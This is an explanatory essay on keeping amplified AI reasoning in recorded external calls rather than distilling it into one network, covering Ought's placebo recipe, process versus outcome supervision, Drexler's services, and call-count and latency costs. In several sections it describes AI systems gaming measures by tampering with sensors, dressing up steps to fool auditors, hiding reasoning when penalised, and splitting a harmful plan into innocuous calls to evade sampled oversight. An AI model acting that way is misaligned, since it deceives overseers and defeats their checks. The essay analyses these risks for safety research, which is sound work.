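# Keeping amplified reasoning external instead of distilling it into one network

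## What it means to keep amplified reasoning external

A program can answer a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones, sending each to a language model as a separate request (a *call*), and building the final answer from the replies. This usually takes more computation than having the model answer in one pass, but it leaves a list of intermediate questions and answers that a person can read. Here, *external reasoning* means reasoning that stays in separate, recorded calls each time the system works. A developer could instead collect the program's answers, train a single network to give the same answers directly, and stop running the steps. The choice matters for AI safety because an overseer can read the recorded steps to see how the system reached its conclusion, and a network trained only on the answers does not write them.

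### Amplification and HCH

Much of the vocabulary comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. *Amplification* means getting better answers from a limited reasoner by letting it consult many copies of itself or other helpers. Christiano, who was then at OpenAI, first tested the idea on a learning system with Shlegeris and Amodei in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). The paper uses the notation Amplifyᴴ(X) for a human expert H working with several copies of a machine-learning system X. H receives a question Q, thinks of a helpful subquestion Q₁, and gets X's answer A₁. After a fixed number k of such exchanges, H writes the final answer A. The system stores the whole exchange as a transcript, (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).

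Their example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. A single copy of X would give a snap judgment. With several copies, one can estimate construction costs, another can look at which neighbourhoods each design serves badly, and H weighs the results. The collaboration can be inefficient, as long as it does somewhat better than a single copy would. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), which shortens the notation to Amp(M) for a model M, points out that in practice something other than a human can sometimes play H's part. In many later systems, a program written in advance plays it.

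If every helper may consult further helpers, the consultations form a tree. Christiano's idealised version of that tree is *HCH*, a recursive acronym for "Humans consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates what that same person would say if he had the machine, so copies consult copies without end. Christiano offered HCH as a precise way to specify a person's considered judgment. Nobody can run the whole infinite tree, so any tree that someone does run is a finite piece of it.

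### One question, taken apart

Ought, a non-profit research lab, was founded to study whether real intellectual work can be broken up this way. It calls the practice *factored cognition*, which means doing intellectual work as many small tasks, each done by a worker who sees only that task. Workers are deliberately kept from carrying anything over from one task to the next, so any information that passes between tasks has to go through the written record.

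One of Ought's working examples was the question of whether a clinical trial used a placebo, a dummy treatment that looks like the real one so that participants cannot tell which group they are in. A trial with a placebo usually gives stronger evidence than one that compares treatment with nothing. The simplest way to split the question is to find the paragraphs of the paper that bear on placebos, ask whether each one, on its own, states that the trial used a placebo, and combine the answers. A careful stranger could check the answer for any one paragraph in a minute by reading it.

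Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) built a fuller version of this at Ought and printed a simplified run in *Iterated Decomposition*. The paper used in that run reported a trial that gave communities in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania either the antibiotic azithromycin or a placebo. The program approaches the question both through the trial's "arms" (the groups it compares) and through the paper's individual paragraphs.

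| Step | Who does it | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|
| What were the trial arms? | Model, after comparing paragraphs in pairs for relevance | Azithromycin, placebo |
| Describe each arm | Model | One got the antibiotic; the other got the same liquid without the drug, in an identical bottle |
| Do any of the arms look like placebos? | Model | Yes |
| Could participants tell which arm they were in? | Model | Yes |
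| Verdict from the arms | Fixed rule | Unclear |
| Does this paragraph show that there was a placebo? | Model, one call per paragraph | Yes, unclear, … |
| Verdict from the paragraphs | Fixed rule | Yes |
| Combined verdict | Fixed rule | Yes |

A *trace* is the stored record of every call in a run and of how the calls connect. Ought built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE) to capture traces, and released it with a tutorial (Ought, 2022). For each function it records, ICE saves the inputs (including the exact prompt), the output and the source code. It shows the calls as a tree that a person can open branch by branch, and it handles runs of thousands of calls.

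In the azithromycin trace, the final answer is right but one of the steps is almost certainly wrong. The model answered that participants could tell which arm they were in, two lines after recording that the bottles were identical. The right answer came from the paragraph route. According to Reppert and colleagues, whenever the arms route found a likely placebo, it also found that participants might recognize it as one, so it returned "unclear". Nearly all of the program's gain over Ought's earlier system came from the paragraphs. They found this by reading traces. From an accuracy score alone, they would have learned that the program worked, and they might have kept running a branch that contributed almost nothing.

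Readers can also inspect the fixed rules. The rule for paragraphs returns "no" if any single paragraph indicates that there was no placebo, regardless of the others. This makes the system fragile, and a reader can object to the rule before it causes an error.

### What is left after distillation

*Distillation* is training a network to reproduce the outputs of a slower or larger system. In the scheme of Christiano and colleagues, the composed system slowly answers a large number of questions, and X trains on the question-answer pairs. The improved X then helps the composed system answer slightly harder questions, and X trains on those too. The transcripts are used to train a second model that imitates H's choice of subquestions, which saves the human time, but X itself learns only from questions and final answers.

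The 2018 paper describes the decomposition as "an artifact of training", which the process discards, and says that the trained network might solve the task in a totally different way. Christiano and colleagues count this as a strength, because solving the parts of a problem independently can be much less efficient than considering the whole problem, and a network trained only on answers can learn the more efficient method.

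For the azithromycin paper, only the paper's text, the question, and the word "yes" remain. Nothing singles out the paragraph about the identical bottles, and the mistaken step and the rule that overrode it are gone. Somebody who doubts the answer can read the paper or ask the network for its reasons, but those reasons would be new output and might not match whatever produced the "yes".

How different could the network's own method be? Reppert and colleagues supply an awkward fact here. As a check on their work they wrote a crude keyword search. It answers "no placebo" if the paper contains a phrase such as "open-label", then "placebo" if it contains a word like "placebo", and otherwise "no placebo". On 48 test trials the keyword search was right 94% of the time, against 98% for the full decomposition. So a network that had learned little more than to spot a word could agree with its teacher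 on nearly every paper. The two methods would part company on cases like one in Ought's dataset, where the control patients simply sat on a waiting list and the study listed the absence of an "attention-placebo control condition" among its limitations. The word is there and the placebo is not. Unless the training pairs include enough papers of that sort, they cannot settle which method the network picks up. (The shortcut is only this good for the yes-or-no question. Asked to describe the placebo, the keyword search got 10% of 20 trials right and the decomposition 65%.)

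People distil anyway because a single network can produce in one call an answer that may take a composed system hundreds, which saves money and waiting time. Christiano's scheme also needs distillation to grow, since without a fast helper each further round of amplification would multiply the size of the tree of calls.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) presents iterated amplification as the solution to a training problem: some tasks are too big for any person to perform or judge, so nobody can supply the examples or scores that a learning system needs. Decomposing the tasks was a way to produce those examples or scores, and the intended end product was a fully automated system that does the whole task directly. A developer who stops before distillation therefore keeps the decomposition, which the scheme's designers meant to discard, and needs separate reasons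 for keeping it.

### Where the reasoning can sit

The reasoning used to answer the placebo question can be in three places. In the run above, much of it is in separate recorded calls. One call receives the paragraph about the identical bottles and returns "yes", and a fixed rule takes that reply as input. The rule receives only the replies, so the verdict cannot depend on anything else. Reppert and colleagues state more generally that if one call writes out some reasoning, and another call has to solve the task from that text without other information that would let it solve the task directly, then the reasoning helped cause the answer.

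Reasoning can also be written as a *chain of thought*, which is text that a model produces in one context before it answers. Ought tried this on the same task by pasting as much of the paper as would fit into a single prompt and asking the model to think step by step about whether the study was placebo-controlled. Anyone can read the resulting reasoning, but the model can draw on any part of the paper in its context without mentioning it. Reppert and colleagues note that nobody can verify from such a passage that the written reasoning was needed for the answer, and that in this version they could not tell which part of the paper the answer was based on.

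The last place reasoning can happen is inside the network. The weights store what the network learned in training, and as it runs, it computes numerical states that it never turns into text (*latent reasoning*). The distilled placebo-answerer would do all of its reasoning here. Researchers can study these states with special tools, but they cannot read them like a list of questions and answers.

These are differences of degree, and the azithromycin run contains all three. The prompt for each paragraph asks the model to reason step by step before it answers, so each call contains a chain of thought. The model is text-davinci-002, a 2022 OpenAI language model whose internal computation is as opaque as that of any other large network. In an external system, only what passes between calls is external. The trace shows which call made the mistake about the identical bottles, but the only evidence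 of why is whatever reasoning the model wrote out. Splitting the task into smaller calls leaves less room for hidden work but never removes it entirely.

A developer can also distil only part of a system. For a related task, finding out how many participants stuck to their treatment, Ought trained a small network to pick relevant paragraphs and left the other steps as they were. The network did this well, but Reppert and colleagues found it less interpretable than some of the methods they tried later. They said they would consider the approach again where they needed the speed of a smaller model. In their paper, they argue for visible steps but also list distillation among the ways to make complex decompositions affordable.

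### Recipes and services

Two families of design keep the reasoning steps explicit instead of distilling them into a network. One is Ought's. The *Factored Cognition Primer*, Ought's tutorial for ICE, calls a program that breaks down a task a *recipe*. It recommends explicit steps because people can supervise them directly (process supervision). The placebo recipe was built for Elicit, Ought's research assistant for people reviewing scientific literature. In 2018, when Ought's work was still a research programme, it accepted decompositions that were far too expensive to run because it expected a trained network to eventually replace them. A product that runs its steps for every user needs recipes it can afford to run.

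The other family starts from a different worry. Writers on advanced AI had typically imagined it as one mind-like agent pursuing its own goals. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed Comprehensive AI Services instead. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) considers AI systems in terms of how people produce them and the tasks they perform. *AI services* are bounded systems that each perform one kind of task and combine to do larger work. A service delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time (Lee, 2021, *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*). Drexler still includes agents, but as "a class of service-providing products" (quoted in EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*). Services also improve AI itself, because research and development is "a bunch of tasks to automate" (Drexler, 2019, *The Comprehensive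 AI Services framework*).

Drexler's units are much coarser than Ought's. A literature review built from services might use one to find trials, another to report whether each trial used a placebo, and a third to grade the risk of bias. A person could read what the services pass to each other. Drexler's definition doesn't require the placebo service to show its intermediate steps, so that service could be a single distilled network. A developer who trained the whole placebo recipe into one model would have given up Ought's design but could still be following Drexler's, as long as the model did only that job and the other services stayed separate.

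## The safety argument for leaving out distillation

A trained network might, in a single call, give nearly the same answers as the placebo recipe, so a developer who keeps running the steps needs a reason besides accuracy. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought gave a safety reason in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They place machine-learning systems on a spectrum from *outcome-based* to *process-based*. Developers of an outcome-based system adjust all of its parts to improve the final result, while developers of a process-based system split the task into steps that people understand and supervise each step directly.

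A system can have separate parts without being process-based. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and shogi, consists of three networks. One turns observations into states, one predicts how a move changes the state, and one estimates how good the position is and which moves to make. Training adjusts all three together to win more reward, so the states that pass between them need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, even though the second network looks like a model of the game. Stuhlmüller and Byun contrast this with the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

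An adviser for business decisions could be of either kind. Its developers could reward decisions that turn out to be profitable. Or they could have a human supervisor judge decisions before anyone acts on them, using AI tools to check the details, and train the adviser to imitate the ones the supervisor judges to be good. They could also have the supervisor narrow the options and the adviser pick the remaining one with the highest predicted long-term returns.

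Stuhlmüller and Byun put Drexler's AI services in the middle of the spectrum, because each service has a clear role in the larger system but learns that role from outcomes. Drexler accepts that *end-to-end training*, which adjusts a whole system at once from its final score, tends to produce black boxes. He argues that black boxes are useful inside bounded services, and that training one undifferentiated system is not the easiest way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving.

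### Two claims and four premises

Stuhlmüller and Byun's short-term claim is about tasks whose outcomes nobody can observe in time. Outcome data is hard or impossible to get for a multi-decade forecast of a vaccine's effects or a decision about AI policy, but easy to get for keeping people watching videos or persuading them in a short conversation. Training on outcomes therefore tends to make AI good at persuasion sooner than at policy. A process-based system could help with policy earlier if people can judge its steps. Stuhlmüller and Byun say the fundamental problem is to reduce a long task to short ones that each make sense independently, and their argument assumes that someone can solve it.

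The long-term argument is that training on results gives AI systems an incentive to game the measure. Nobody can measure "no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so developers train on substitutes, which never fully separate things that are good from things that seem good. As systems become more capable, corrupting a sensor or an institution may become the easiest way to get a high score. Never training on results removes that incentive, an approach Ought calls "safety by construction".

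To get from there to a case against distillation takes four premises:

1. Training on measured results rewards whatever raises the measurement, including tampering with it.
2. People can judge the steps of an important task without waiting for the result.
3. Each component does the job that its place in the decomposition gives it, and little else.
4. A network trained to copy the finished answers would lose the protection that the separate steps gave.

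Stuhlmüller and Byun do not argue that distillation always loses this protection. For a search engine, they suggest breaking "Is this result trustworthy?" into subquestions, such as whether the author is an expert, and distilling the module for each subquestion into its own network. They object to training across the modules, because people can then no longer interpret each module separately. The argument for keeping the steps external therefore applies most strongly to distilling a whole decomposition into one network.

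### Gaming a judgement instead of a result

If training doesn't score results, it still scores each step by the supervisor's opinion, and a system can learn to please a supervisor. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Steven Byrnes (2023) examines this problem in a version of the idea from Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky. Researchers now also call it MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The AI alternates between thinking, without live internet access or human contact, and proposing a step. People audit a small share of the proposals without carrying them out, and each rating changes only the thinking that led to that proposal. The AI never learns from what happened after a real action, so if an action happened to gain it money or influence that helped with the task, training would not reinforce the habit.

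Byrnes agrees that this solves the problem it targets, in which developers unknowingly reward small grabs for power until the AI makes large ones. But it also trains the AI to propose steps that look better to auditors than they are. He expects the AI's explanations of its steps to grow more elaborate and gradually become disinformation where auditors cannot check them. Karnofsky answers that making steps look good to auditors is not the sort of habit that ends with an AI out of control, and Byrnes is inclined to agree. That answer addresses catastrophe but not ordinary errors. In a medical review, for example, a step that looks better than it is may be a wrong statement about a drug.

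There is some evidence that supervising steps can improve results as well. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer, using a set of mathematics problems called MATH. Feedback on each step led to significantly better performance, even when judged by final answers. But the experiment supervised the steps of a chain of thought that wasn't separated into calls, and mathematics has final answers that anyone can check, so the result is little evidence about vaccine forecasts.

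Scoring each step does not amount to process supervision either. Many developers compute step scores from final results, by estimating how much each step changed the expected reward. A research summary from IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a theoretical paper that supports this practice. It reports that the *advantage function*, which measures how much better a step is than the model's typical behaviour, is provably an optimal source of step-level reward, while the expected reward from a step onward, without that comparison, is not. The paper also finds that learning from outcomes is about as hard as learning from step-level supervision. These results concern learning efficiency. For safety, step scores computed this way have the same weakness as the final score, because a misleading step that raises the expected reward still scores highly.

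### Steps that a supervisor cannot judge

Byrnes's stronger complaint is that process supervision may make an AI much less capable. He imagines an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes emailing the bolt supplier to ask what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. The proposal may be excellent, but the auditor would need to understand much of the design so far, plus some metallurgy, to know that. Because the AI optimizes only for the audit, the audit must also distinguish the useful email from a thousand or a million similar ones that wouldn't advance the project. Byrnes thinks this could require auditors to redo much of the project.

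Byrnes's next example is a request to spend $225 on an official laser-safety standard because the AI says it is uncertain about one of the rules. An auditor can judge whether the purchase sounds sensible but cannot see whether the AI is uncertain. So the training favours purchases that look informative to the auditor over ones that would teach the AI something. He also points to move 37, a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which worked for reasons human experts could not follow. Process supervision rules out real-world actions of that kind unless the audits are thorough enough for the auditors to understand the AI's reasons. He thinks the resulting loss of capability could be so great that the AI achieves nothing significant. If so, and if Christiano is right that safe systems must be competitive with unsafe ones, the approach would fail.

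Byrnes assumes that future AI will learn by planning and reinforcement, roughly as a brain does within a lifetime, and he says his conclusions may not carry over to language models. He also says he is not discussing Ought's version. Factored cognition relies on tasks that need no wider context, so his point raises the question of which work can be divided into such tasks. Aeroplane design perhaps cannot be, unlike checking a trial for a placebo.

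A builder can also keep the steps external without training anything on audits. The placebo recipe ran on a ready-made language model, and Ought's staff improved it by reading traces and rewriting steps. Capability then depends on how well people can prescribe a process. One commenter on Ought's essay doubts that people know the right processes, and worries that fixed ones would limit a model's creativity. Stuhlmüller and Byun would presumably reply that the system can do the decomposing itself, since they treat choosing the subtasks as one more subtask. That removes the limit but gives the model the part of the work that is hardest to supervise. Byrnes himself allows that people may want to rule out move 37. Where a mistake would be grave, refusing to act on reasons nobody can follow is a sensible policy, though it sacrifices a good deal of capability.

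### Harm inside a call and between calls

Byrnes at first called the phrase "process-based" almost a shell game. Suppose an AI is working on cheaper laser sensors for cars. It thinks, prints "Step 1 is to list the different technical approaches", thinks again, and prints a smaller step. The printouts look like a process when read in sequence, but each one results from thinking that nobody saw, and that thinking could include quite different planning.

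Stuhlmüller and Byun do not deny this, and say that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent. They argue that it is easier to know what each component is doing when there is less hidden computation and less unreadable memory between visible steps. They worry most about a model that hides extensive knowledge, on the scale of a new branch of science, and they think that small calls leave less room for it. Byrnes is open to this argument for a single pass through a language model, but he is not reassured about an hour of brainstorming with a large scratchpad and a saved copy of the internet. He says that he cannot name the point between them where he would start to worry. So whether a component does "its job and little else" depends heavily on the size of the call. If a system makes five calls that each run for hours, its trace is short and most of its reasoning is hidden.

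Even a call that reads only one paragraph may go to a large model with broad knowledge and whatever faults its training left. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises Drexler's original picture for neglecting foundation models, large models trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. If one foundation model fills every role, the call that checks a step may share the faults of the call that wrote it. Drexler's update, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, recommends using models with different capabilities, knowledge and roles, and critics that keep no memory of earlier exchanges. He thinks developers can make models diverse through training or through prompts. Prompts alone seem a weak way to do this, since two copies of a model still share whatever the prompts don't change.

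Calls that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Drexler's 2019 report describes a system with full access to the internet and the goal of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. Such a system might bet on a price falling and then manipulate the news, or crash a power grid, to make it fall. If that plan were divided into calls, some would be ordinary requests to place a trade, summarise a company's weaknesses or draft an article. An overseer who sampled calls one at a time could approve all of these. The overseer could detect the plan only by looking at how the calls connect, for example by seeing that the reply from the trading call appears in the instructions for the article.

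Drexler acknowledges that stable, well-understood components can produce unexpected behaviour in combination. He expects developers to find it easier to prevent this than to confine a self-modifying agent that works against them, but that comparison doesn't show how to prevent it. Four years later he still listed avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour as something to study. A trace helps because it stores the connections between components, but people have to read it as a record of how one system behaves, rather than just mark each answer right or wrong.

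### What the distilled network adds

Distilling a composed system creates a second learned system that people have to assess. The distilled system may reach the same answers by a different procedure, as the keyword search did, and it produces no intermediate replies that people can compare with the composed system's.

Developers could keep the composed system and compare its answers with the distilled network's on a sample of questions to catch differences. This would miss rare differences outside the sample, and it would not show whether the two reach the same answer for the same reasons. A distilled network can also pick up traits from its teacher's outputs that aren't visible in the text, a risk that later experiments examine directly.

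Distillation, however, trains a business adviser to give the advice that the composed adviser would have given, rather than to achieve real-world results. Nothing in that training rewards it for raising profits, by corrupting a sensor or by any other means. The gaming argument, the core of Stuhlmüller and Byun's long-term claim, therefore applies to it only weakly, unless its developers later tune it on profits. The better reasons against distilling are that the distilled adviser's behaviour on unfamiliar questions is uncertain and that an overseer can no longer check it.

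Distillation can make a component safer in one respect. Drexler lists it among the ways to constrain AI from outside, because training a smaller model limits how much information it holds. A small network that can only answer placebo questions has less capacity for anything else than a general model prompted to answer them. Replacing one step with that network loses little if people can easily test the step's answers, but more is lost when a large general network absorbs a long chain of judgements, because no one can check them separately.

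Drexler argues that a black box built for complex work would have to recreate the structure of the task inside itself, where nobody could see it. Christiano and colleagues allow that a distilled network might instead do the task in a totally different way. In either case, the network's ordinary output would not show what the network had learned.

### Whether a large composition is easier to predict

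Ivan Vendrov, commenting on *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, doubts that process-based systems stay easier to reason about as they grow. He thinks that if he knew the outcome and environment a network was optimised for, he could probably predict its behaviour and failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. Both kinds of system fail on adversarial inputs, but he expects these to be easier to generate automatically and guard against for the trained network. He concludes that it might be better to use limited human supervision to specify the outcome.

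This point has force, because a program can be hard to understand even when each line is readable, as the nearly useless branch of the placebo recipe showed. But Vendrov's comparison is strongest when the test environment resembles the one in use and somebody can label the right answers. Knowing that a network learned from ordinary trial reports gives a fair idea of how it will do on the next one, but much less idea of how it will treat a paper that mentions placebos only to say that the trial lacked one. To find that failure by automatic search, the developer needs a reliable way to tell that the answer is wrong, and the short-term claim is about tasks that lack one.

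A developer might also predict a network's error rate well without being able to tell which judgement led to a particular error. For a low-stakes, repeated task, that prediction may be enough. But when a single decision has serious consequences, an overseer needs to examine the reasons for it, which Vendrov's argument does not provide.

### The pull back towards results

A system without distillation can still be trained on outcomes. Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of WebGPT, a question-answering system that searches the web. They describe it as learning whichever search strategies lead to highly rated final answers, whereas a process-based version would imitate the searches that people make. WebGPT's searches and extracts remain readable, but ratings of the final answers have shaped what it looks for. The same sort of training could teach an *orchestrator*, the program or model that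 decides which calls to make, to ask only the questions whose answers favour a popular conclusion. The selection of calls could then be biased even if every call in the trace were accurate.

Developers will feel pressure to train these systems end to end. Stuhlmüller and Byun say that end-to-end training could almost always improve a system on any single measure, and that it replaced more structured designs in computer vision and language processing. They hope that an advanced process-based system could protect its own structure. One component might propose changing some weights to improve results, and another would reject the change because it blurs the components' roles. They admit that this covers only individual systems and assumes a fairly sharp distinction between components with clear roles and those without. Vendrov asks why the people who maintain such a system would install a component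 that rejects these changes, when their incentive is to improve results.

A reply in the thread points to one incentive. Training on an outcome in one setting, without knowing how the system achieves it, risks failure in another, and maintainers would worry about that even if they ignored catastrophe. Vendrov suggests that modular systems might also survive because their parts can be reused. A robot arm could combine a general vision network with a general action network, linked by a common way of representing objects, and many other products could share the training costs. His economic argument seems plausible, but reusable parts need not be readable, since the two networks could communicate through a list of numbers.

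Stuhlmüller and Byun think people would be in good shape if most systems were largely process-based by the time AI transforms the economy, with small amounts of outcome-based optimisation. They leave open how small is safe, and the WebGPT case suggests that where the optimisation is applied matters as much as the amount. Tuning the orchestrator affects which evidence the rest of the system sees, whereas a change to how a search engine weighs its features affects one calculation.

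### Cognitive emulation and open agencies

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), by the London AI company Conjecture, states a stricter version of the position. It proposes combining simpler systems that imitate human reasoning instead of building powerful end-to-end ones. Conjecture wants systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". It calls computation "Magic" when nobody knows how it works, and asks developers to use as little of it as possible and record where they use it. Conjecture modeled this on the programming language Rust, which makes programmers mark the sections of code that lack the usual memory-safety guarantees.

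Conjecture also wants to keep its systems' capabilities within the human range, where people already know roughly what failures to expect and where existing laws were designed to work. A commenter objected that people have not learned to build safe institutions even out of humans, citing the race between AI companies. Conjecture concedes that its path to general AI is slower. It notes that Deep Blue, a chess computer that took a great deal of bespoke work, was far weaker than AlphaZero, which is in some sense simpler. Conjecture withheld most technical details from the proposal, saying that other companies were racing. Outsiders therefore had no design to test. A later Conjecture page describes training language models for specific, predictable tasks and using them sparingly as components.

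These rules would permit some distillation. Conjecture accepts either a neural network or ordinary code for a function, as long as nothing unaccounted for happens behind it. A network could therefore replace one well-understood step if someone showed that it does only what the step did. But distilling the whole composition would replace many small, marked areas of Magic with one large area.

Drexler's open agency model divides the work by role. Generative models propose many plans, independent critics help people choose among them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small increments with a budget and a schedule. Other components monitor the results and guide revisions. Because other components act on the plans, the plans have to exist outside the model that wrote them, and Drexler says that people may be able to read them too, "with caveats". A badly explained plan is a good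 candidate for rejection. He accepts single agents for narrow, fast tasks such as driving, but argues that merging planning, decision, action and auditing into one opaque process would be a serious disadvantage for something like building a factory.

Drexler stresses that he is describing roles, not the systems that fill them, so an arbitrarily capable model could write the plans. The critic would see the finished plan but not necessarily the reasoning that produced it, and so would be in much the same position as Byrnes's auditor. The advantages are that the critic can compare competing plans and that the planner does not carry them out. Neither Drexler's essay nor Conjecture's reports an experiment, so they show how widely people have arrived at the position but add no evidence that it works.

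### When external steps would help

Keeping the steps helps only if the builder also meets several other conditions, one of which is that the steps are informative. A recipe with one call to "analyse the paper" and another to "give the verdict" would be external in form, but an overseer would learn almost nothing from reading it. A useful step has an answer that someone can check against a limited piece of evidence, and a different answer would change what follows.

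The program also has to enforce isolation between calls. If every call receives the whole paper, or can read a shared memory, a model can reach its verdict in one call and write the other replies to fit. The placebo recipe prevents this by giving its final rule only the replies. Later experiments measure how much isolation improves *faithfulness*, meaning whether the recorded steps produced the answer.

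Someone has to read the trace and be able to stop or correct the system afterwards. With thousands of calls per question, people will have to read a sample or use other models to choose what they read, and some of the reading has to follow information from call to call. If nobody reads the trace, the developer runs the extra steps and gains only the ability to investigate after something goes wrong.

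Finally, training must not reward a model for hiding what it does. If developers penalise suspicious text in the trace but still reward the final result, the model can satisfy both demands by doing the same thing without writing about it. It is safer to score each step on whether it is right, regardless of the final answer's score. For the azithromycin paper, developers would then correct the call that misjudged the identical bottles, even though the verdict was right.

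## How cost and delay grow with the number of steps

A developer who keeps the steps external has to run them every time someone asks a question. The number of model calls depends on how the question is decomposed, and it is easiest to count for a regular tree. Each question splits into b subquestions, each of those splits into b more, and the splitting stops after d levels, where one call can answer each question directly.

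### Counting the calls

Every question above the bottom level takes two calls, one to split it and one to combine the replies. There is one such question at the top, then b, then b², and so on, which adds up to (bᵈ − 1)/(b − 1). The bottom level has bᵈ questions at one call each. The total is therefore

calls = 2(bᵈ − 1)/(b − 1) + bᵈ

If each question is split into four subquestions over three levels, 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 questions each take one call to split and another to combine the answers, or 42 calls in total. Answering the 64 questions at the bottom takes one call each, which brings the total to 106.

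Delay can grow more slowly than the number of calls, because calls that don't need each other's replies can run at the same time. The *critical path* is the longest chain of calls that must run one after another, and it sets the shortest possible delay. In the regular tree, it consists of d splits on the way down, one answer at the bottom and d combinations on the way up, so its length is 2d + 1. If d = 3 and each call takes 2 seconds, the critical path is seven calls long, and the tree takes 14 seconds with full parallelism or 212 seconds in series, compared with 2 seconds for a single call.

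| Depth (b = 4) | Calls | Critical path | Fully parallel | In series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 6 s | 12 s |
| 2 | 26 | 5 | 10 s | 52 s |
| 3 | 106 | 7 | 14 s | 212 s |
| 4 | 426 | 9 | 18 s | 14 min |
| 5 | 1,706 | 11 | 22 s | 57 min |

A tree with one more level consists of two new calls and b copies of the old tree. Each extra level therefore multiplies the number of calls by slightly more than four but adds only 4 seconds to the parallel delay.

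Trees of other shapes can also end in the same 64 bottom questions. Splitting each question in two over six levels takes 190 calls and 26 seconds, while splitting once into 64 takes 66 calls and 6 seconds. But one call then has to generate all 64 subquestions and another has to evaluate all 64 replies, so part of the saving comes from moving most of the difficult judgement into two calls, where an overseer cannot follow it.

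Ordinary code can replace some calls without that loss. For example, the paragraph route of Ought's placebo recipe needs only one call per paragraph, and those calls can all run in parallel.

Counting calls can also exaggerate the cost. Providers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, so a call that reads one paragraph costs much less than one that reads a whole paper. If a hundred calls each read a different paragraph of a hundred-paragraph paper, together they read the paper once, plus a hundred copies of the instructions.

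The 14-second figure is optimistic because it requires 64 calls to run at once. If the provider allows only ten, and the program finishes each level before starting the next, the tree takes 15 rounds, or 30 seconds. Calls also vary in speed. If all calls normally take the same time, every call in a regular tree lies on a longest path, so one slow call anywhere delays the answer. Suppose one call in a hundred takes 10 seconds instead of 2. About two-thirds of runs would then include at least one slow call, and those runs would take at least 22 seconds even if all 64 calls could run at once.

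### Plans with the same cost and different delays

Most real systems are less regular than this, and their orchestrators can choose between plans. A plan's cost is the total cost of its calls, and its delay is the total time along its slowest path, so a cheaper plan is not always faster.

Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Parallel Multi-Agent Systems*, trained an orchestrator to account for delay. Their method, LAMaS (Latency-Aware Multi-agent System), builds on MaAS, an earlier orchestrator that chooses from a set of operations, such as writing a solution, revising one or running code, and arranges them in layers. LAMaS runs the operations within a layer in parallel instead of one after another, as MaAS does, and adds a penalty for delay during training. These changes cut the critical path by 38–46% in the January paper.

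The same three researchers posted a second paper, *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems*, in July 2026. It added a minimum accuracy that training has to maintain and a small controller that can stop a run early. It measured delay in seconds, whereas the January paper had counted the tokens written along the critical path. Shi and colleagues later revised the January paper, which now has the July paper's title and main results. The two papers are therefore stages of one project, and neither is an independent check on the other.

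The January experiments showed that a method can reduce delay while costing more. On competition mathematics problems, LAMaS shortened the critical path by 46% compared with MaAS but cost about 2.7 times as much, because it tried more things in parallel. In the later experiments, two methods had similar costs but different delays. *Self-consistency* has a model write five solutions independently and then picks the most consistent answer. GDesigner is a learned system in which agents pass messages to each other. On grade-school mathematics problems, self-consistency cost $0.0019 a question and took 10.6 seconds, while GDesigner cost $0.0018 and took 32.3 seconds. GDesigner was also more accurate (93.3% compared with 89.9%), so some of the extra time may have improved its answers.

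LAMaS reached 93.7% on the same problems in 11.7 seconds. Shi and colleagues report that it reduced delay by 55.6–75.6% across four sets of questions, relative to the strongest learned systems they tested. Those percentages match a comparison with MaAS, the most accurate rival overall. Compared with the fastest rival on each set, LAMaS reduced delay by 53–68%.

The training method gives each operation a share of the delay penalty equal to ℓ/T, where ℓ is the time along the longest path through that operation and T is the delay of the whole plan. An operation on the critical path gets the full penalty. If the longest path through another operation takes half as long, that operation gets half the penalty, because speeding it up would not bring the answer any sooner. During the run, after each operation finishes, the controller uses the fraction of the plan completed, the agreement among the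 answers and the type of question to decide whether to launch the rest.

Simpler ways to save time did worse. When Shi and colleagues added only a delay penalty to training, without the accuracy minimum, the weighting by path or the controller, accuracy was 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points lower than with full LAMaS, and delay was only 2–11% lower than with training that ignored delay. They also tried two rules that stop GDesigner's runs early and require no training.

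| GDesigner with | Accuracy, grade-school maths | Delay | Accuracy, professional questions | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 93.3% | 32.3 s | 64.3% | 46.7 s |
| Stop when any two agents agree | 92.6% | 26.9 s | 62.9% | 39.5 s |
| Remove half the agents at random | 91.4% | 21.4 s | 61.1% | 29.3 s |
| LAMaS training and controller | 93.3% | 20.6 s | 64.3% | 28.3 s |

Both rules lowered accuracy on both sets of questions. The losses on the professional questions are hard to interpret, though, because they were smaller than the standard deviation of GDesigner's accuracy on those questions, which was 3.6 points over three runs. The mathematics results vary less, and removing half the agents lowered accuracy on them by about two standard deviations.

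Even the faster plans are slower than a single call to the same model. LAMaS took 2 to 5.5 times as long, depending on the questions, and cost 2.5 to 10 times as much. Many of its operations write a complete solution, and one operation can involve several calls, so LAMaS provides evidence about scheduling but very little about whether people can follow the steps.

Applying this training to a factored recipe would again produce an orchestrator trained on outcomes, with no reward for keeping the steps an overseer needs. A call that checks another call's work is an obvious candidate for removal if it rarely changes the answer, even though it may be the most useful line in the trace. The developer could make such calls compulsory, but this would give up some of the time saved.

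### Reusing answers to repeated subquestions

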